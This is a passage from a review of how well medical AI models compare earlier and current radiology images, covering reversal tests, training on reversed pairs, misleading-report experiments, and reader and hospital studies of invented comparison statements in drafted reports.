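A large fall in score suggests that many correct answers did not come from comparing the images. But a steady score does not prove that the model compared them, because the score of a model that always answers "stable" does not fall either.

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, ran such a test on CheXthought-VLM, which they had trained on the spoken reasoning of 501 radiologists and trainees, and on MedGemma 1.5, a newer version of Google's medical model. Each model received 100 series of X-rays in correct, reverse and random order, and had to describe how the patient's condition developed.

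| Model | Correct order | Reversed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXthought-VLM | 95% | 87% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 59% | 24% | 43% |

When the images were in reverse order, at least 35 of MedGemma's 59 correct answers became wrong, compared with at least eight of CheXthought-VLM's 95. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that their model follows what the images show rather than assuming a usual course of events.

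This conclusion is less certain because the paper does not define a correct answer for a reversed or shuffled series. If the models had to describe the change in the order shown, a high score suggests that they compared the images. If they had to describe the patient's real course, they also had to work out the true order, which is a different skill.

The score may also depend mainly on whether a response made any comparison. Across the three image orders, MedGemma gave 126 correct answers in 300 responses. It mentioned a comparison in 42% of responses, which is also 126. If only responses with a comparison could count as correct, every comparison MedGemma made was correct, even with the images in reverse order. That is implausible. More likely, the scoring gave credit for almost any comparison, in which case MedGemma's fall to 24% means it compared less often, not that it confused improvement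 with worsening.

CheXthought-VLM could also have learned to invent comparisons from its training data. About 40% of the studies are the patient's first in the collection, yet 84% of the recorded explanations refer to change or stability over time. Readers could open the original report after about two minutes, so they may have repeated its comparisons with images they had never seen. Some of these references are probably harmless, because the count includes normal findings described as stable. When the researchers gave the model no image, it described abnormalities every time.

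### Training on reversed pairs

Models can also be trained on reversed images. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (Ko, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applies its method, TILA, in three stages.

First, the model learns to match pairs of X-rays with reports. A report that describes no change should match the pair in either order, but one that describes a change should match the pair only in its original order.

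Next, the model learns to label a finding as improved, stable or worsened. It sees every pair in both orders, and the label is reversed along with the images. If y is the original label and I(y) the reversed one, the loss is

L = ½ [CE(f(earlier, current), y) + CE(f(current, earlier), I(y))]

where f gives the model's probabilities and CE is minus the log of the probability of the right label. A second loss makes the two sets of probabilities mirror each other. If the model gives "worsened" a probability of 0.5 in the original order but "improved" only 0.2 in the reversed order, training pulls the two numbers together.

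Finally, when the model is in use, it judges each pair in both orders and averages the results.

The next table shows results on MS-CXR-T, a set of image pairs labeled by radiologists. The scores are averages over three labels and five kinds of finding. The last column counts an answer only if the model was right with the two images in both orders.

| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Both orders |
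|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | 60.1% | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| BioViL-T, retrained without TILA | 61.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| BioViL-T, retrained with TILA | 64.1% | 63.7% | 57.4% |
| Always "stable" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Here, BioViL-T was trained for the task, which explains why it did much better than on *CheXTemporal*. Even so, almost a third of its correct answers became wrong when the order was reversed.

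TILA raised the score for answering correctly in both image orders by 18 percentage points, but the score for the original order by only 3. A model that learns to reverse its answer when the images are swapped will be right in both orders more often, even if it detects change no better than before. The results from a private hospital collection are more convincing because accuracy in the original order also rose, from 55.3% to 66.1%. On *CheXTemporal*, however, a TILA model scored 23.9%, below the original BioViL-T.

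The score for both orders can also hide poor performance on findings that changed, because "stable" is the right answer in either order. If BioViL-T recognised every stable finding, its 42.2% would mean it was right in both orders for only 13% of the findings that changed. For the TILA version, the figure would be 36%. These are the lowest values that fit the scores, and the true ones are probably higher. In an extreme form of this problem, Ko and colleagues found that a model can start to answer "stable" for everything if it trains on reversed pairs from the beginning.

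Reversal is also an imperfect test of medical knowledge. Pneumonia can leave a scar after it heals, so recovery does not look exactly like the illness in reverse. Ko and colleagues consider the test most suitable for changes in size, density or extent, such as the amount of fluid in an effusion.

### Separating the earlier report from the scans

A test also has to separate the effect of the images from that of the earlier report. In their brain MRI study, Patel and Liu used a factorial design to vary each input while keeping the other fixed. They included or withheld the earlier report, both with and without the scan swap described above. The table shows the RadGraph score for each combination.

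| | Patient's own scans | Another patient's scans | Contribution of the scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the earlier report | 0.384 | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| Without the earlier report | 0.260 | 0.206 | 0.054 |
| Contribution of the report | 0.124 | 0.139 | |

The earlier report contributed much more than the scans, but the scans contributed more when the report was missing, so the two inputs contain some of the same information. For example, a brain tumour named in the earlier report is often still visible on the new scan.

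Patel and Liu used another patient's scans instead of blank ones because the model had not been trained on blank scans, which could have lowered the score just by being unfamiliar. They had also withheld the earlier report in 30% of training steps, so the model had been trained to work without it.

With the correct scans but no earlier report, the model scored barely above the 0.247 that another patient's reference report would get, so its text contained little that was specific to the patient. But the earlier report is probably less important than these scores suggest, because the language model GPT-5.4 wrote the reference texts from the patient's two real reports, and they therefore share content with the earlier one.

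The study also tested whether the image encoder preserves change, by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier recognised diseases on a single scan with an AUC of 0.77, but found where two scans differed with an AUC of only 0.60 (0.5 is chance). Each patch in the encoder covers about 16 millimetres of the brain, while a new tumour may measure less than one. A separate module for calculating the difference between the scans therefore received little information about change, and it raised the RadGraph score by only 0.0009. This may also explain why the model described 46% of worsened cases as stable and only 27% as worsened.

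Training can make a model use the scans more. Patel and Liu added a penalty that applies unless the correct earlier scan makes the reference text clearly more likely than another patient's scan does. They also withheld some earlier reports. Together, these changes raised the contribution of the scans from 0.026 to 0.039. The overall score fell by 0.006, so a developer looking only at that score would have rejected the changes.

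### Misleading reports and another patient's X-ray

An earlier report can be wrong, and a hospital system can attach the wrong patient's image. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and MedGemma 1.5, respond to such errors. The models first chose the main finding in a current X-ray from 12 options, then answered again with extra information, some of it misleading. For the misleading information, a radiologist had either rewritten the earlier report to suggest a different finding or approved an earlier X-ray from another patient who had that finding.

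| Information added | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Patient's own earlier report | 28.1% |
| Earlier report rewritten to mislead | 60.9% |
| Patient's own earlier X-ray | 29.2% |
| Another patient's earlier X-ray | 35.7% |

The models' answers depended heavily on the content of the earlier report but hardly at all on which patient the earlier X-ray came from. Rewriting the report increased the share of lost answers by 33 percentage points, while using the wrong patient's X-ray increased it by less than 7. When a misleading report changed an answer, the new answer was the suggested finding 65% of the time, compared with 18% for a misleading X-ray.

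The test measures how well models identify the current finding, not change, but a model that makes so little use of the earlier image is unlikely to compare it carefully with the new one. From the current image alone, the models chose the right finding in only 8% to 36% of cases, so some of their correct answers were lucky and could have changed for any reason. In a small trial, a prompt that warned GPT-5.5 about conflicting information reduced the effect of misleading text.

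MI-CXR, a 2026 benchmark by Cho, Han and Do, covers several intervals between X-rays instead of one. Lee and colleagues point out that it, like other longitudinal benchmarks, assumes the earlier information is reliable. It can therefore measure how well a model uses a history, but not whether the model would notice that the history is wrong.

Swapping images can mislead researchers, because a model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the finding. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making two swaps in questions about whether a finding is present. One replacement X-ray has the same correct answer as the original, and the other has the opposite answer. A model that reads the image should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

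Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% of its correct answers after the first swap and 15.0% after the second, so its answers depended on the image but not on the finding. Four other systems changed 18% to 26% of theirs after the first swap and 48% to 60% after the second. They therefore used the finding, although they often failed to detect that it had appeared or disappeared.

The same design could test comparisons. A researcher could keep the current X-ray and replace the earlier one, first with an X-ray that shows more fluid and then with one that shows less. The model's answer should switch from "decreased" to "increased". None of the studies described here ran this test.

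### How well radiologists agree on change

A model cannot match radiologists' labels perfectly if radiologists disagree among themselves. Ko and colleagues describe cases in MS-CXR-T where one reader judged an effusion stable and another judged it better or worse. They attribute such disagreements partly to the lack of shared criteria for how large a difference counts as change. *CheXTemporal* cannot show how common these disagreements are, because only one radiologist labelled each case.

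Sharma and colleagues had between two and 36 readers per image, but measured their agreement on which findings were present, not on change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.90 for pleural effusion, 0.44 for lung opacity and 0.30 for pneumonia. Access to the original report probably raised these figures. Agreement on change could be lower, because readers have to judge two images, or higher, because seeing an obvious change can be easier than naming a faint opacity.

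The readers' wording suggests that change is often hard to judge. They used cautious phrases such as "likely" in 64% of explanations that referred to change or stability, compared with 43% of other explanations. The share was 77% for worsening findings. Patients who are getting worse also tend to have more complicated X-rays, so the comparison may not be the only reason the readers were unsure.

Without a rate of agreement on change, it is unclear how much of a model's error comes from uncertain labels. Reversal tests, which swap the order of the two examinations, partly avoid this problem. A model that calls a finding "worse" in one order should call it "better" in the other, whatever the correct label is.

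### How often a comparison depends on the images

None of these experiments traced each comparison in a generated chest X-ray report back to the two images, so any overall figure is an estimate. The most useful evidence is the share of all answers that were correct in both image orders. For BioViL-T, this was 42% on MS-CXR-T and 31% on the private hospital collection; with TILA, it was 57% and 55%. Some of those answers were "stable", which a model can get right in both orders without looking at either image.

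BioViL-T only chose a label in these tests. The brain MRI model wrote full reports, and in the reversal test described earlier, its stated direction of change flipped in 27% of cases. That figure may understate how much the model used the images, because the earlier report was left unchanged and still supported the original answer. A model that used the scans might also have answered "stable" instead of reversing its claim.

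These results suggest that roughly a quarter to a little over half of comparisons depend on the images, with the higher figures coming from models trained on reversed pairs. The share is probably lower for claims of improvement or worsening than for claims of stability. CheXthought-VLM would be an exception, since at least 82 of its 100 answers were correct in both orders, but this result needs to be repeated with a stated definition of a correct answer.

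## Reader studies and use in hospitals

Most of the reader studies described here count invented comparisons together with other errors. The study with the clearest separate count covers only 22 examinations and does not grade how serious each invented comparison was. Studies of AI drafts in practice have measured time saved and overall report quality, which give only indirect evidence about invented comparisons.

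### Physicians' counts at a hospital in Dalian

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, tested a new generator on 22 chest X-ray examinations from Xinhua Hospital in Dalian, China. The generator looks up reports on similar X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and adjusts how much weight to give them for each patient. It does not receive the patient's earlier examinations.

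In one of the paper's two separate reviews, an exploratory one, clinicians found an unsupported comparison in eight of the 22 cases (36.4%), a missed major finding in 15, and at least one major issue in 21. With so few cases, the true rate of unsupported comparisons could be between about 17% and 59%.

In the other review, two physicians assessed reports by a baseline model and by the new one on the same examinations.

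| Reports with | Baseline | New model | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupported comparison | 20 of 22 | 9 of 22 | 0.001 |
| An unsupported statement about a device or procedure | 15 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 0.021 |
| Any incorrect or unsupported statement | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 0.500 |

The P value of 0.001 comes from a test that pairs the two reports on each patient. This value is possible only if the new model avoided an unsupported comparison in 11 cases where the baseline made one, and never made one where the baseline avoided it. It is unclear why the new model did better, because no part of its design specifically targets comparisons. One of its published reports on a MIMIC-CXR patient still contains "Hilar contours are stable". Its reports also did poorly on clinical labels, with an F1 of 0.071 on the Dalian cases, compared with 0.099 for the baseline.

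Fan and colleagues call both reviews exploratory and warn against comparing their counts, because the procedures and definitions differed. The two-physician review was not a formal blinded study with reports in random order, and no senior radiologist settled disagreements. The researchers identified which model wrote each report by matching the text, so they cannot confirm exactly which files the physicians saw.

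The physicians may not have worked independently either, so their review may be closer to one opinion than two. Their notes on what the baseline reports had missed were identical in 21 of 22 cases. Two doctors working separately would be unlikely to use the same wording that often unless the notes were very short or came from a list.

### Larger studies without a separate count

For Flamingo-CXR, Tanno and colleagues asked 16 radiologists to correct reports without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. The radiologists classified each error as an incorrect finding, a wrong location or a wrong severity, and marked whether it was clinically significant, meaning that it could harm the patient or influence treatment.

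References to earlier examinations were counted as "incorrect findings". In abnormal MIMIC-CXR cases, the model's reports averaged 0.27 errors in this category, out of 0.41 errors in total. Invented comparisons account for at most about two thirds of the errors, and probably far fewer.

The readers saw only a frontal view of the current examination, so they could not tell a true comparison from an invented one. They may also have marked some of the original radiologists' genuine comparisons as errors, which would make the model look better by contrast.

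*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) evaluates MAIRA-X, a longitudinal model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 examinations, with three readers for each report. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the original ones.

A wrong comparison would usually count as a "sentence error", meaning one that a reader can fix by changing an existing sentence. Readers found at least one sentence error of any kind in 12.3% of the model's reports and 11.0% of the radiologists'. If the readers checked comparisons against the earlier images, wrong ones must have been fairly uncommon. The researchers later sorted the errors by finding or device, so a false claim that an effusion had worsened would appear under "pleural effusion".

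### The dispute about harm

*ReXErr*, by Rao, Zhang and colleagues, describes a method for adding realistic errors to reports. Its introduction says that false or missing findings are harder to detect than references to nonexistent earlier examinations, and much more problematic clinically. The paper cites two surveys for this view but does not test it.

The published examples show that some comparisons are hard to spot. The method uses the language model Llama 3.1 to label each sentence as correct, wrong or neutral. Sentences that refer to earlier examinations should be neutral, because an algorithm could not check them without more context. But in one example, "There has been removal of the right-sided chest tube" has the label "correct", although it is a comparison.

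The opposing view is that false stability can delay treatment, and that even a harmless comparison takes time to check.

If a patient has never had an X-ray, a radiologist can check the list of earlier examinations and see that any comparison is invented. If earlier X-rays exist, "unchanged" is plausible, and the radiologist has to compare the images to find out whether it is true.

In the effusion example, greedy decoding wrongly produces "unchanged" for 58 of 100 patients. The errors are easy to catch for the 30 patients who have no earlier X-ray, but the other 28 include 17 or 18 whose effusion has grown. The errors most likely to delay treatment are therefore among the harder ones to notice.

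Some evidence suggests that most invented comparisons are not severe. In the blinded reading of 33 examinations described earlier, preference training roughly halved the comparison lines, yet the share of reports with a major error stayed at 64%. But other major errors were so common that they could have hidden any benefit. ReXVal, the dataset with six error types, would allow a more direct test because its radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately for each type.

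The risk also depends on who or what uses the draft. A radiologist who would open the earlier X-ray anyway loses little time, but an emergency doctor acting on an unedited draft might never compare the images. Software can also act on a draft. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues tested a program that searched AI drafts at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention.

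To avoid alerts about known cases, the program ignored any draft with a sentence that mentioned a pneumothorax along with a word such as "stable", "smaller" or "improve" (the study's supplement has the full list). An invented "stable" could therefore have suppressed an urgent alert. The program missed nine of 33 urgent cases, but according to the paper, this was because the drafts reported no significant pneumothorax, not because they falsely called one stable. The program sent no alerts to doctors during the test.

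### Correction time and missed errors

The same study measured how long radiologists took to write reports in ordinary care. They averaged 159.8 seconds per examination when they had drafts to edit, down from 189.2 seconds before. The results varied widely, and seven of the 22 radiologists were slower with the drafts.

The supplement also reports that each changed word was associated with about 1.2 extra seconds of writing time. In one published example, the radiologist's edit switched the description of pulmonary edema between "has improved" and "is unchanged". If every removed and added word counts as a change, that correction would take about five extra seconds.

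This is only a rough estimate of the time a wrong comparison adds, because the statistical model covers all kinds of edits and explains only a quarter of the variation in time. The model also cannot isolate the time a radiologist spends checking a comparison that turns out to be right, since such a check leads to no edit.

The drafts had no measurable effect on the quality of the final reports. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of the 11,980 written without them. In a blinded review of 800 reports, half of them written with drafts, other radiologists found no difference in clinical accuracy.

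The reviewers were well placed to catch false comparisons because they received X-rays of the same body part from the previous month, the five most recent ones even if older, and any other comparison study named in the report. However, the published results cover only overall accuracy and broad types of error. If drafts had led to one extra false comparison per 100 reports, the 400 reports written with drafts would have contained only four extra, too few for this review to detect.

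Drafts also saved time in smaller tests. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes one in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, and their average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds with the drafts. These averages include any time spent on comparisons with earlier examinations but do not show how much.

Radiologists may become less critical of drafts, though the evidence for this is indirect. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study of 756 chest X-rays in which radiologists approved a growing share of drafts without changes. The researchers suggest that confidence in the drafts had grown. If the drafts had not improved, the radiologists may have learned to ignore trivial faults, or may have let more errors through.

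Acceptance rates do not show how often AI-generated reports invent comparisons with earlier examinations. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The study also counted false-positive and false-negative findings, but an effusion wrongly described as unchanged is neither, because the effusion is present and the report mentions it.

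None of these studies separately measured the time radiologists spent correcting comparisons or counted the false comparisons that remained in signed reports. Researchers could test this directly by inserting false comparisons into drafts, giving radiologists the earlier images and counting how many false comparisons they left in.

### How drafting systems obtain earlier examinations

Northwestern's system searches the electronic health record for the patient's most recent X-ray of the same body part. It places the earlier examination in the left half of a single image and the current one in the right half. The prompt includes the name of the earlier examination and how long ago it took place, for example "within 24 hours". If the search finds nothing, the left half is black and the prompt contains "None".

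The developers trained the model on about 4.2 million examinations arranged this way, so it had many examples from which to learn that "None" means it should not compare. The marker can still be misleading if the radiologist used a CT scan or an X-ray from another hospital. The model does not receive the earlier report.

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) write that the model made by Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, automatically compares the current examination with an earlier one when a user opens the case. They acknowledge that subtle changes are harder to detect in a single pass, and say that for these the production version reads each examination separately and then compares the two readings.

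Reading each examination separately could prevent some invented comparisons, because a patient with only one examination has only one reading. But a mistake in either reading can create a false change. Suppose that a model detects a small effusion 80% of the time and that its mistakes on the two X-rays are independent. If the effusion is stable, the model will detect it only on the current X-ray in 16% of cases and report it as new. In another 16%, it will detect it only on the earlier X-ray and report it as resolved. The method can also miss growth if both readings describe the effusion only as "small".

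The company's report gives no error rate for comparisons. It illustrates the feature with one case of worsening pneumonia, in which the prompt identified the current and earlier X-rays and asked for any changes. Harrison.Rad 1.5 and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 both described the worsening correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 also reported worsening on the right, but described an improvement on the left, where the reference report noted a new opacity.

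The company's main quality score is not a good test of comparisons with earlier examinations either. In one of its examples, the reference report describes "increasing" consolidation at the base of the right lung. The model's report mentions the consolidation but not the increase, and the company still treats the report as clinically correct.

Harrison.ai states that no regulator has cleared the model for clinical use. At Northwestern, radiologists who use the drafts must confirm that they have interpreted the images independently and corrected the text where necessary. Only approved radiologists can see the drafts, and a draft never serves as the sole interpretation. These rules apply to the whole report, so the radiologist is also responsible for its comparisons with earlier examinations.

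In *AI and Chest X-Rays* (2026), published by the Radiological Society of North America, a radiologist, Dr. Hong, lists hallucinations among the problems with AI-generated preliminary reports. This is one expert's general warning about such systems and does not set a professional standard for comparison statements.
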